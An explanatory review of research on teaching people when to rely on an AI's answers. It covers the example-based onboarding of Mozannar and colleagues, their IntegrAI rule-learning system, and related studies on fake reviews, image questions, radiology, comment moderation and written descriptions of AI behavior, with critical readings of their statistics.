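The pair of cases in the third step is meant to convey the radius. If the example is a question about a soccer club that the AI gets wrong, the pair might be a question about a soccer coach, which the AI also gets wrong, and one about a basketball coach, which it gets right. Without the basketball question, a learner could easily conclude that the AI is bad at all sports questions.

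### What crowd workers learned

To test the method, Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks. The workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require combining several facts. They could answer each question themselves or press a button to let the AI answer. The researchers removed one relevant sentence from every passage, which made some questions impossible to answer from the text and gave workers a reason to use the AI.

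The researchers first analyzed SAE-large, a leading system for this task at the time, but found only a few small regions where it did badly, such as questions ending in "in common". So they sorted the questions into 11 topics, including plants, movies, soccer and politics, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. This let them check whether workers had learned the right lessons, but real failure regions are rarely so clear.

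The researchers randomly assigned 50 workers to each of three conditions. The taught group went through the four steps with nine examples chosen by the algorithm. The highlights group answered nine examples chosen by LIME, a program that estimates which words most influenced an AI's answer. They received feedback, saw those words highlighted and wrote lessons, then looked through nine more examples. They never saw contrasting cases or a description of the neighborhood. The untaught group went straight to the test.

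Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback. The AI was right on seven and wrong on eight. Workers in the taught and highlights groups could reread their lessons but had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it. The untaught group saw the answer before deciding. The scores are F1 scores, which measure an answer's word overlap with the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| | Taught | Highlights | Untaught, AI's answer visible |
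|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| F1, questions workers answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| F1, questions left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |

The taught and untaught groups had practically the same overall scores, but this doesn't settle whether teaching helped, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answers to the test questions. Mozannar and colleagues hid the answers from the taught workers so that they would have to rely on what they had learned. Teaching may have helped about as much as seeing the answers, or neither may have helped. A fourth group with neither teaching nor visible answers would have shown which. The researchers also did not measure how well workers do without any AI, so the experiment cannot show whether people and AI together did better than people alone.

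The visible answers also make the other rows harder to interpret. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that untaught workers may have pressed the button when the AI's answer matched their own, since this took less effort than selecting the answer. Matching answers are likely to be correct, so this would raise the untaught group's score on questions left to the AI and lower it on the remaining questions, where they and the AI disagreed. But this cannot fully explain why the taught group did better on the questions they answered themselves, because they also beat the highlights group, which had the same test screen.

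The comparison with the highlights group is therefore fairer, and it favors the four-step method. But it does not show which part of the method helped, because the two groups saw different examples and only the taught group got contrasting cases.

The taught workers scored only 50.7 on the questions they left to the AI. If they had chosen those questions at random, they would have scored about 46.7, the AI's score on the whole test. The AI's errors followed simple rules without exceptions, so workers who left it only the topics it got right would have scored 100.

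One reason is that many workers didn't learn the rules. The researchers read the lessons without knowing the workers' test scores and found that 25 of the 50 taught workers had described the topics correctly, with sentences such as "The AI is bad at answering questions about movies". Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question instead of the topic. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant, for instance that the AI had omitted important terms. In the highlights group, 14 of 50 got the topics right, so the four-step method taught more people. Still, it failed to teach half of its learners the right lesson, which is a serious weakness. In its successor, IntegrAI, Mozannar and colleagues no longer left the wording to learners.

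Taught workers with correct lessons scored 62.8 overall, against 53.5 for the others, a statistically significant difference. The lessons may not have caused it, because the researchers did not control who learned correctly. Careful readers would probably write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly, even if the lessons were useless. The detailed scores fit this explanation, since workers with correct lessons did much better on the questions they answered themselves (73.9 to 60.6) but only slightly better on those they left to the AI (53.4 to 50.0). Even these workers often did not follow the rules they had written.

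The model predicts that people fall back on their prior habit where no example applies. Teaching did not cover two of the 11 topics, and the taught group scored 43.0 on questions left to the AI in those topics, compared with 51.4 in the taught topics. The difference is in the expected direction but is not statistically significant, because the two topics had too few questions.

### Does careful selection matter?

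Mozannar and colleagues compared the algorithm's examples with random ones under otherwise equal conditions with simulated learners, but not in the experiment with crowd workers. The simulations used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The simulated person always recognized six of the classes and guessed on the other four. The AI, an image classifier, was right 90.46% of the time.

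| Teaching | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.98% |
| 4 examples chosen by the algorithm | 96.3% |
| 4 typical examples chosen by clustering | 94.58% |
| 8 random examples | 95.3% |
| 14 examples chosen by the algorithm | 96.5% |
| 14 typical examples chosen by clustering | 96.5% |
| Best possible choices | 97.91% |

Four carefully selected examples raised accuracy by more than five points. The clustering method, which ignores the person's and the AI's abilities, produced about two thirds of that gain with the same number of examples and caught up at 14. Careful selection therefore matters most when there is time for only a few examples.

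The simulated person was an ideal learner who learned every neighborhood and recommended choice perfectly and always followed the recommendations. The task was also unusually neat, because the person's strengths coincided with the classes and photos of the same class tend to lie close together in the AI's embedding. The 96.3% is an estimate of how much information four examples can carry, and it does not predict what people would learn from them.

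An experiment with real people found no advantage for selected examples. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) taught people to spot fake hotel reviews using the patterns a simple AI had found. Writers who have never stayed at a hotel in Chicago tend to mention the city's name where a real guest would mention specific places, so the AI treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception. In the researchers' "model-driven tutorial", participants judged ten reviews. After each judgment, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, and highlights on the ten words that had influenced the AI most.

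Lai and colleagues picked the ten reviews at random for one group, to cover as many important words as possible for another, and to repeat important words after a gap for a third, since spaced repetition helps students remember. A fourth group read guidelines drawn from research papers, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives, a fifth got both guidelines and examples, and a control group had no tutorial. Each of the six groups had 80 people, who then judged 20 new reviews without help.

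People were right about 60% of the time whichever tutorial they had taken. Only those who had seen random examples or read the guidelines did significantly better than the control group. Selected examples did not beat random ones, although the researchers had predicted in advance that they would. About 90% of those who got both guidelines and examples called the tutorial useful, the highest share of any group, but they were no more accurate than the rest.

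Interviews with 16 students suggest why the tutorials taught so little. Many of those who saw examples memorized words without understanding them, and one said he could not find "a rhyme or reason" for why some words counted as genuine and others as deceptive. In a later experiment with another 480 people, Lai and colleagues highlighted influential words during the test as well. People who had taken a tutorial now did better than those who had not, whichever AI and type of highlighting the researchers used. But they were still right only about 70% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the simple AI.

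These tutorials were not designed to teach people when to defer. The AI happened to be right on all ten reviews in each tutorial, so participants could learn to judge reviews more like the AI did, but not where to overrule it. The null result for selecting examples therefore concerns learning a task from an AI's patterns, and selection may matter more for learning where the AI errs. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison for that purpose with real people.

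### Practice with feedback

Much of what people learn from examples may come from answering and being corrected. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, using an AI that answered questions about pictures. They picked seven questions by hand, such as "Is it raining?" and "How many people are there?", and drew 100 pictures at random for each, though Mozannar and colleagues later described the experiment as teaching with seven hand-picked examples.

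Each worker was given a single question. For 50 pictures, they guessed whether the AI would answer it correctly and found out immediately whether they had guessed right. They then did the same for 50 new pictures without feedback. Workers who had received feedback were right about 76% of the time, compared with 62.66% for those who had not. Always guessing that the AI would be right would have scored 58.29%, so workers without feedback could barely anticipate its errors.

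Workers in another version of the task had to predict the AI's exact answer, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21.27% to 51.11%. They noticed, for example, that the AI could not count well and relied on the general layout of the scene. The AI often answered "no" when asked whether it was raining, whatever the picture showed. In both versions, adding explanations, such as maps of the parts of the picture that influenced the AI, made no significant difference.

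These gains are larger than any that Mozannar and colleagues found with crowd workers, but the learners also had an easier job. They practiced on 50 pictures instead of nine examples, and the test used the same question as the practice, so they did not have to work out how widely a lesson applied. They also only predicted the AI's behavior, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues left for future work whether better predictions lead to better joint decisions. The AI, which dates from 2016, had a habit of giving a stock answer whatever the picture showed, a crude pattern of error that people could pick up quickly.

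### Examples in medicine

Doctors are the kind of user Mozannar and colleagues had in mind, experts who have to decide how far to rely on an AI. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested examples with seven radiology residents and a medical student, using an AI that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays.

They used Bayesian Teaching, which also relies on a model of the learner. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) describes the general method, which rates sets of examples by how closely a simulated learner would match the AI's decisions after seeing them. In their study, the simulated learner was a small program with the same structure as the final stage of the AI, fitted to only four X-rays. For each new X-ray, the method drew 10,000 sets of four at random and picked one that would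 almost certainly lead the learner to the AI's diagnosis. Every set contained one correct positive diagnosis, one correct negative, one false alarm and one missed case.

Mozannar and colleagues' method selects a few examples to cover a whole range of future cases. Folke and colleagues used Bayesian Teaching to select four examples that make a single decision predictable, so doctors would need new examples for each patient. That may be practical for a difficult case, but it is closer to an explanation than to onboarding.

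The participants first diagnosed an X-ray themselves. They then studied the four examples and predicted the AI's diagnosis, which they got right on 6 of 8 X-rays on average. The AI was wrong on half of these X-rays, so a radiologist who diagnosed all 8 correctly and assumed the AI would agree would have predicted 4 of its diagnoses correctly. But before predicting, participants saw a map of where in the X-ray the AI had found signs of a collapsed lung. The AI derives its diagnosis from that same map, so the map may have revealed much of the answer. The study had only eight participants and no group without examples, so it cannot show how much the examples contributed.

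*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports two preregistered field experiments in a teaching hospital, in which novice doctors practiced diagnosing cancer on ordinary cases, with or without an AI's predictions. Those who practiced with the AI later diagnosed more accurately without it, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. They also rejected the AI's advice less often when it was right. The researchers conclude that practicing with the AI gave the novices a better mental model of it, so they weighed each prediction instead of always deferring.

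This is a more realistic test than a simulated AI on a crowd-work site, but the novices also became better at diagnosis. The 2021 model's assumption of fixed skill therefore doesn't hold for trainees. A program that chose examples based on trainees' error rates at the start of training would soon be using outdated figures.

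## Can rules about when to rely on an AI be learned from data?

IntegrAI, the 2023 successor to the example-based method, searches records of people's decisions for kinds of cases where people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model then writes a rule for each kind, such as "ignore the AI on highways at night".

In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, people who learned such rules became better at spotting traffic lights in blurry photos but no better at answering exam questions.

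### Finding the habits worth changing

IntegrAI needs cases with known answers, the AI's answer to each, people's answers when they work alone, and data on whether they use the AI when they have it. For the traffic-light task, the researchers blurred photos taken from cars. The AI was Faster R-CNN, an object detector from 2015. Twenty-five people judged photos first without the AI and then with it.

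A button labeled "Use AI Answer" recorded reliance. The researchers told people to press it only if the AI had helped them, and not if they had reached the same answer alone. The measure therefore depends on people knowing whether the AI influenced them. Someone who felt reassured by the AI's answer but clicked "Yes" instead would not be counted as having relied on it.

These people supplied data on only 400 photos, but the search for rules used about 7,000. The researchers therefore trained programs on the 400 to predict how people would answer the other photos and when they would press the button. They adjusted the programs until the overall rates matched those of the real people. But matching rates do not ensure that the predicted mistakes fall on the right photos. This matters because, in the 2021 simulations, not knowing where a person errs did far more damage than not knowing their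 habits.

For any group of cases, IntegrAI computes what a rule would add:

gain = sum over the cases of (loss if people follow their habit − loss if they follow the rule)

If each wrong answer has a loss of 1, a rule's gain is the number of additional right answers it produces. Suppose a group contains 100 photos, and the AI is right on 60 of them and people alone on 80. If people use the AI on a random half, they get about 70 right, so the rule "ignore the AI" gains 10. If they already use it on only 10 photos, they get about 78 right, and the same rule gains only 2.

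Each group is a neighborhood in the embedding space. A case belongs to it if

‖w ∘ (z − c)‖ < γ

Here z is the case's embedding joined with the AI's answer, c is the center of the neighborhood and γ is its radius. The weights w scale each dimension, so a neighborhood can depend heavily on one feature and not at all on another. Because z includes the AI's answer, a rule can apply only to photos where the AI reports no light, for example. Unlike in the 2021 method, the center need not be a real case, and a larger γ means a larger neighborhood.

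Three limits keep the neighborhoods teachable. In one of the tests described below, each neighborhood had to contain between 1% and 20% of all cases, because users rarely meet a very small group and cannot picture a very large one. The right choice, "use the AI" or "ignore it", had to be the same for at least 80% of its cases. Each new rule also had to gain at least 2 over the rules already found.

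The usual optimization methods need the gain to change smoothly, but it jumps as a neighborhood's radius grows because each case is either inside or outside. IntegrAI therefore treats membership as a number that rises quickly from 0 to 1 at the boundary, and subtracts a penalty when a neighborhood breaks a limit. The program tries several starting points and improves the best one at length, once for "use" and once for "ignore". It keeps the better rule and searches again. For a new case, it takes a majority vote among the rules that apply. If none apply, it falls back on people's habit, as the 2021 model did.

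Besides using or ignoring the AI, a person could weigh its answer and then decide. Mozannar and colleagues left this third option for future work, although many people probably use advice this way.

### From a neighborhood to a sentence

A neighborhood is a set of numbers, so the next step is to describe it in words. The researchers give GPT-3.5 short captions of 15 random cases from inside the neighborhood and 5 from outside, and ask for a description that separates the two groups.

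The program then uses the description as a search query to find the outside case that resembles it most and the inside case that resembles it least. A reader of the description would be most likely to misplace these two cases. The program adds both to the examples and prompts GPT-3.5 for a new description.

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with photos of highways at night without cars. GPT-3.5's first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not that the road was empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The search then found two examples, a highway on a clear night inside the neighborhood and a city street full of cars outside it. After these were added, the next description contrasted a clear highway with busy city streets. One round later, the description was "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various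 weather conditions".

### The card, the lessons and the reminders

Before any lessons, users practice the task on their own and then read a human-AI card, a one-page profile of the AI. The card for the traffic-light task gave the AI's average accuracy as 78% and people's as 72%. It also described the AI's inputs and outputs, the source of its training photos, and its accuracy on certain groups of photos. The AI was right on 62% of photos with one to four traffic lights and 86% of photos with none.

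The lessons follow, one for each neighborhood:

1. The learner judges a case from the neighborhood, with the AI's answer on display and the option to use it.
2. The learner finds out whether they were right and whether the AI was right.
3. The learner reads the rule, its description and the accuracy of people and the AI in the neighborhood, and can browse more cases from it.

At the end, learners repeat every lesson whose case they got wrong. One lesson for the exam questions recommended relying on the AI for marketing questions, where the AI was right 92% of the time and people were right 40% of the time.

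In the 2021 lessons, learners wrote the rule themselves, while here they are given it. This removes one source of error, but also the check on how learners understood the description.

The third element is a reminder at decision time. When a new case falls into one of the neighborhoods, the program displays the rule and its description next to the AI's answer, so users don't have to remember the rules or work out which one applies. The researchers told participants that the recommendations were not always correct.

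### Tests with simulated people

Before the experiments, Mozannar and colleagues checked how well a simulated person would do by following the rules perfectly. They compared ten neighborhoods from IntegrAI with ten each from Domino, k-means (a simple clustering method) and the 2021 algorithm. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong.

| Data | IntegrAI | Domino | K-means | 2021 algorithm |
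|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred road photos | 17.8% | 18.9% | 19.0% | 18.9% |
| MMLU exam questions | 45.3% | 48.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| Sentiment of short texts | 20.2% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| People in everyday photos | 22.6% | 22.7% | 23.2% | 23.8% |

IntegrAI led by about one point on the road photos and matched at least one rival on each of the other three sets. On every set except the short texts, the simulated person made mistakes at random at a fixed rate (20% on the road photos, for example). Such a person has no weak spots, so these tests mainly show whether a method finds the AI's weak spots. They barely test whether it can find cases where a person does badly and should rely on the AI.

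The researchers also tested whether IntegrAI finds true regions. They planted some in the data by making the AI and the person each 95% accurate on certain kinds of cases, 60% on others and 75% on the rest. For instance, the AI might be good in clear weather and the person bad at night. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance match, to measure how well the neighborhoods matched the planted regions.

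IntegrAI scored 0.17 on the exam questions, 0.07 on the everyday photos and 0.02 on the road photos. The competing methods did no better on the first two but slightly better on the road photos, where Domino and k-means scored 0.05. The conference version of the paper used different settings and reported 0.41 for the exam questions but only 0.06 for the road photos. IntegrAI therefore hardly recovered the planted regions in the road photos, the kind of data where the lessons later helped people.

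Neighborhoods can still be useful when they don't match the planted regions. For example, a neighborhood that contains parts of two bad regions can support a good rule, but it will be hard to describe because its cases have no single feature in common.

The description step did better in its own test. The researchers took groups of photos that all contained the same object, such as an apple, and asked for a one-word description of each group. The description of the apple photos was "fruit" when no photos from outside the group were included, and "apple" when they were. On a 100-point scale of similarity to the object's name, the descriptions scored 65.1 without outside photos and 67.0 with them. Ten rounds of correction raised the score to 68.0, but that gain was well within the margin of error. Naming an object that appears in every photo is also much easier than describing a neighborhood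 of cases where people tend to misjudge when to rely on the AI.

### Traffic lights

For the main experiment, Mozannar and colleagues recruited four groups of 50 people on Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Participants judged sets of 20 blurred photos. The AI gave an answer and a confidence score, and drew a box around any light it found.

One group worked both alone and with the AI, in random order. A second group took IntegrAI's lessons and then worked with and without reminders, also in random order. A third group took a different form of onboarding, and a fourth got reminders but no lessons.

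| Condition | Accuracy | Corrected p-value against person with AI | Pressed "Use AI Answer" | Seconds per photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 0.272 | – | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 0.455 | – | 5.4 |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | – | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| Lessons | 82.6% | 0.042 | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| Rival onboarding | 80.4% | 0.261 | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| Reminders only | 81.4% | 0.206 | 21.4% | 8.7 |
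| Lessons and reminders | 79.9% | 0.268 | 66.5% | 7.6 |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with using the AI without lessons, and people also decided faster. The p-value, adjusted for the six comparisons in the table, is 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The taught group also scored higher than the AI alone and people alone, which would be complementarity. But the researchers report no test of either difference, and a rough calculation from their standard errors suggests the lead over people alone is of borderline significance.

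It is less clear that IntegrAI's rules caused the gain. Mozannar and colleagues argue that practice alone does not explain it, because the group given the rival onboarding did not improve significantly. But unlike the lessons, the rival onboarding used neighborhoods found by Domino and stopped after the feedback, so learners never saw a rule or a description. If it was worse, either difference could be the reason.

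The rival may not have been worse than the lessons. The lessons beat it by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 on the difference, and beat the reminders-only group by 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.2. If one condition differs significantly from untaught people and another does not, that doesn't prove the two differ from each other.

The descriptions add to the doubt, because all ten are vague and most could fit nearly any photo in the set. One covers city streets and highways "with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage". Seven mention traffic lights, although the user's task is to decide whether the photo contains one. It is hard to see how anyone could have matched a blurry photo to one rule and not another.

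People may have learned something simpler. Mozannar and colleagues asked participants how they had decided and had GPT-4 summarize the replies, in what they call an informal analysis. The taught group stood out for using the AI when they were unsure, for instance when the lights were far away. Some also considered the type of road or the presence of cars, which the researchers think could come from the lessons.

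A simple lesson of this kind can explain the button data only if people applied it well. Per hundred photos, taught people pressed the button on 9 more than untaught people and got 5.4 more right. If the extra presses explain the gain, more than half of them must have corrected a wrong answer. Using the AI on nine random photos would have barely changed their accuracy, since the AI was about as accurate as the people. Alternatively, the taught group may have become better at reading blurry photos, or used the AI's answers without pressing the button.

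Every group had also seen the human-AI card, so the experiment measures what lessons add to the card but not the effect of the card itself. The card may even have misled people, because it put the average person six points behind the AI, while unaided people in the experiment did as well as the AI. Part of that discrepancy may come from the test, because for every 20 photos, the researchers included three without blur to catch inattentive participants and counted these in the results.

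People with both lessons and reminders pressed the button on 66.5% of the photos, a figure that looks out of place in the table. The same people pressed it on 25.5% when they had no reminders, and the reminders-only group pressed it on 21.4%. The conference version has the same figure, and the researchers do not comment on it. It may be an error, or people may follow reminders only after lessons have given them a reason to. People who mostly copy an AI that is right 79.0% of the time should score about the same, and this group scored 79.9%, which would fit the second explanation. But in the exam experiment, adding reminders to lessons made people press the button less often. Until someone repeats the experiment, the figure cannot be used as evidence of how reminders affect reliance.

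### Exam questions

The second experiment used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the AI. The researchers chose 14 subjects: five in which the model did much better than its average, five in which it did much worse and four in between. Participants saw the model's answer with a one-sentence explanation and answered 15 questions per condition. They took seven lessons. The researchers left out the rival onboarding because they lacked the money to include it.

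| Condition | Accuracy | Pressed "Use AI Answer" | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 52.8% | – | 30.6 |
| AI alone | 72.9% | – | – |
| Person with AI | 75.0% | 40.0% | 23.6 |
| Lessons | 74.4% | 40.6% | 21.0 |
| Reminders only | 69.8% | 34.2% | 29.5 |
| Lessons and reminders | 73.7% | 34.5% | 22.9 |

The lessons made no difference to accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons. First, the AI was 20 points better than people, so there was little to gain from overruling it. Second, GPT-3.5's explanations often contained signs that its answer was unreliable, such as "the answer cannot be provided with the given information". People who read this knew not to trust the answer, even without a lesson.

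Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment tests neither. A group that saw the answers without explanations would have tested the second. The card allows a rough estimate for the first. It gave the AI's accuracy as 42% to 44% in three of the 14 subjects (global facts, machine learning and moral scenarios) and people's average as 50%. If people also scored 50% in those three subjects, always overruling the AI there would gain about 7 points on three fourteenths of the questions, or 1.5 points overall. The standard error of each group's score was about 1.7 points, so even perfect use of these lessons might not have produced a detectable improvement.

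The card may also have taught the "untaught" group much of what the lessons covered. Everyone learned from it that the AI was right on 85% of questions in management and marketing, 86% in psychology and sociology and 42% in global facts. The neighborhoods that IntegrAI found also follow subjects, and six of the 11 descriptions listed in the paper concern topics that the card covers. Another description, of questions "on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", fits so much of the test that it could hardly help anyone.

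Stringham and colleagues, who suspect IntegrAI's noisy descriptions, did find a benefit from teaching when they measured error anticipation instead of team accuracy.

Reminders without lessons lowered accuracy by about five points and added six seconds per question. In MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* (2023), Mozannar suggests that people who get only recommendations become confused, and that they don't like taking orders. But the drop in accuracy may not be real. Its corrected p-value was 0.101, which misses the usual threshold, though Mozannar and colleagues call it weakly significant. In the traffic-light experiment, people with only reminders were slightly more accurate than people without them, though they took longer. The reminders for the exam questions may simply have been worse, given descriptions like the one above.

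The null result and its explanation may not apply to models newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, which may be weak in different subjects and phrase uncertain answers differently.

### Rules that people write themselves

People who know a field can also write the rules. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested this in online comment moderation. In conditional delegation, people decide in advance which kinds of cases they trust an AI with, and the AI then acts alone on those. The approach suits decisions too numerous and too minor for a person to look at each one.

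Each rule in this experiment was a single word. The system reported a comment only if it contained the word and the AI judged it toxic. Many moderators on Reddit, a discussion site, already use simpler rules that report every comment with a certain word. These rules also catch people who swear in a friendly way. The AI can make the same mistake, and when the researchers tried a version of their AI on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because of its false alarms.

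Lai and colleagues recruited 240 crowd workers and had each write at least ten rules. The workers could search for a word and read the comments that contained it. Some saw the AI's verdict on each comment, others also saw highlights on the words behind the verdict, and a third group saw the verdicts, the highlights and a list of the words the AI relied on most. The rest wrote simple rules without seeing anything from the AI. In each condition, half of the workers worked with comments from Wikipedia, the source of the AI's training data, and half with comments from Reddit, on which the AI did much worse.

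The main measure was precision:

precision = toxic comments reported ÷ all comments reported

On both sites, the workers' rules had statistically significantly higher precision than the AI alone. On Wikipedia, they also beat the simple rules, so people and AI together did better than either alone. On Reddit, they had no significant advantage over the simple rules, and workers who had seen the list of the AI's top words did worse than those who wrote simple rules when the researchers counted all of a worker's rules together.

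The list sped up the writing but led people to adopt words without checking them. One common swear word was a good rule on Wikipedia but a poor one on Reddit, where people also swear without hostility. Every group that saw the AI's output for Reddit comments had the word among its ten most popular choices, but the group that wrote simple rules did not. On Wikipedia, the AI's verdicts could help people find useful words they might not think of. For example, "you" works poorly as a simple rule, but it works with this AI, which can usually tell an insult from an ordinary remark.

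Higher precision does not prove that people had learned where the AI errs. A comment must pass two filters, the word and the AI's prediction, and adding a sensible second filter usually raises precision even if the person who chose it knows nothing about the first. To see whether studying the AI helped, one could combine the simple-rules group's words with the AI's predictions and compare the result with that of people who had studied the AI. Precision also ignores toxic comments that no rule covers. Lai and colleagues chose it because volunteer moderators have little time and many comments, but it would be the wrong measure for a doctor, because missing a case can be worse than raising a false alarm.

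IntegrAI needs records of people's decisions and cases with known answers, while people can write rules by hand without either. In the MIT News article, Mozannar names the amount of available data as the biggest limitation of onboarding. However, hand-written rules need a feature that people can name, and a blurry photo has no keywords to search for. Mozannar and colleagues present their method as a way to learn such rules automatically for other kinds of data. The two approaches have not been tested against each other, and their results are hard to compare because the workers' rules were applied automatically, while people trained with IntegrAI had to apply theirs case by case.

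Lai and colleagues leave open how moderators should revise their rules after the AI is updated. With IntegrAI, a team could keep its records of how people answer alone and run the new AI on the same cases. It would still have to observe people using the new AI, because their habits may have changed too.

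## Do written descriptions of an AI's behavior improve decisions?

A behavior description leaves the decision to the user, unlike a reliance rule. Cabrera and colleagues say such descriptions can include accuracy figures, common patterns and potential failures. Their examples for a program that writes picture captions are "our system often describes mountain climbing as skiing" and "our system can produce run-on sentences".

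An experiment with 225 crowd workers and three tasks tested whether written descriptions of an AI's behavior help people make decisions. On two of the tasks, people who had an AI with descriptions made better decisions than people who had no AI. But they did not do significantly better overall on any task than people who had the same AI without descriptions.

### Actionable, simple and significant

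One of Cabrera and colleagues' three principles for writing descriptions was that they should be actionable. An actionable description helps users decide whether to override the AI and, if so, what to answer instead. The skiing example does both, because a user who reads "skiing" in a caption can check whether the picture shows climbers. A description such as "Our system is often wrong about mountain photos" would only help users decide whether to override.

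A description should also be simple, partly because Bansal and colleagues found that people form better mental models of an AI whose errors are easy to define. Cabrera and colleagues also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw more details about a model became worse at noticing its mistakes, apparently because of information overload.

Finally, a description should be significant. Designers should describe only behaviors that are common or have serious consequences, because people who receive constant warnings start to ignore them, a problem called alert fatigue. The coverage measure from Stringham and colleagues reflects how common a failure is but not how serious, so a rare failure that could kill a patient would deserve a description despite its low coverage.

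The principles are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. No group got a long, vague or trivial description for comparison.

### Reviews, satellite images and birds

Cabrera and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $2 for about 15 minutes, with no bonus for right answers. Each person did one task without an AI, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions of its behavior. Each combination of task and condition had 25 people, or about 23 after the researchers removed those who failed an attention check or scored below 10%.

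Everyone judged 30 cases. Twenty came from the whole data set, and five each from two groups on which the AI did badly.

| Task | Possible answers | First weak group | Second weak group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this hotel review genuine or fake? | 2 | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| What does this satellite image show? | 10 | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
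| Which bird is this? | 10 | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, two of the five in the first weak group and one of the five in the second. Its accuracy was 22 of 30, or 73.3%, but the researchers told people it was 90%. They wanted to imitate an AI good enough to be worth using, and an experiment with an AI that was really 90% accurate and had two very weak groups would have taken too long.

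In the third condition, each of the ten cases from the weak groups came with a description, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" for reviews or "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time" for images.

The table gives the results. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the difference in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
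|---|---|---|---|
| All cases: AI with descriptions vs. no AI | +6 to +22 (p < 0.001) | not significant | 0 to +16 (p = 0.048) |
| All cases: AI without descriptions vs. no AI | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| All cases: AI with vs. without descriptions | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Ordinary cases: AI with descriptions vs. no AI | +10 to +31 (p < 0.001) | +1 to +10 (p = 0.007) | significantly higher |
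| Ordinary cases: AI without descriptions vs. no AI | +3 to +24 (p = 0.007) | 0 to +9 (p = 0.026) | significantly higher |
| First weak group | no differences | no differences | no differences |
| Second weak group | no differences | no differences | AI without descriptions worse than both other conditions |

The third row, which covers descriptions, is empty, but this doesn't prove that the descriptions were useless. The two significant intervals in the first row are 16 points wide, so the experiment could detect an advantage over the plain AI only if it exceeded roughly eight points, and many useful improvements are smaller than that.

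Descriptions most clearly helped people correct the AI's errors on the woodpeckers. Without an AI, people could often tell the two species apart. People did significantly worse with the AI's answers, which were wrong four times out of five, and significantly better again when they also had the description. On the bird task as a whole, people with descriptions scored higher than both the AI and people working alone, a result called complementarity, but Cabrera and colleagues report no significance test of the lead over the AI.

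On satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help, so an AI that was right 73.3% of the time could do little to improve their decisions. They also noticed and corrected many of its errors without a description.

The results on reviews are the most puzzling. People were right 56% of the time without the AI and about 70% of the time with descriptions, judging by the middle of the interval. People with descriptions would have scored higher by copying the AI, and much higher by using the descriptions to decide when to reverse its answer. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on 20% of a group, the opposite answer is right on 80%. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on ordinary reviews and reversed it whenever a description appeared would have gotten 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of 30 right, or 87%.

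Cabrera and colleagues think the review descriptions didn't make it clear enough what to do, since participants may not have known whether to override an answer that was probably wrong. That seems right, even though participants could have worked out the correct response from the figure with simple arithmetic. A description such as "The AI is usually wrong on reviews like this, so choose the opposite" might have worked better, but it would be closer to a reliance rule.

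### More reliance where there was no description

Descriptions had a more consistent effect on the 20 ordinary cases, where people seemed to follow the AI more. This surprised the researchers, who had expected descriptions to help mainly on the cases that came with one. They suggest that an AI seems more reliable when its errors are confined to well-defined groups, and that people who meet unexplained errors may become wary of everything it says.

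*Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 literature review, summarizes an older experiment with a similar result. People who had watched a simulated aid make errors distrusted even reliable aids and relied on their own judgment instead. Those who had been told why the aid might err relied on it more.

The evidence from Cabrera and colleagues for this effect is weaker than their discussion suggests. On ordinary cases, people with an AI were more accurate than people without one, whether or not they also saw descriptions. Those who saw descriptions were more accurate than those with the AI alone, by about seven points on reviews and one on satellite images, but Cabrera and colleagues report no significant difference between these two groups on any task. They also infer how much people relied on the AI from how accurate they were. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, so a more accurate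 person had probably accepted more of its answers, but some people would have reached the same answers alone.

People with and without descriptions of the AI's behavior gave it similar, mostly favorable ratings for helpfulness, trust and willingness to use it again. These ratings would not have revealed any effect the descriptions had on what people did.

On reviews and birds, the groups with descriptions improved over the 30 cases, by an estimated 18 and 9 points from the first case to the last. On reviews, they started out no better than people with the plain AI and pulled ahead only later, so people may need a few cases of practice before a description helps. Cabrera and colleagues had no hypothesis about this in advance and call the analysis exploratory.

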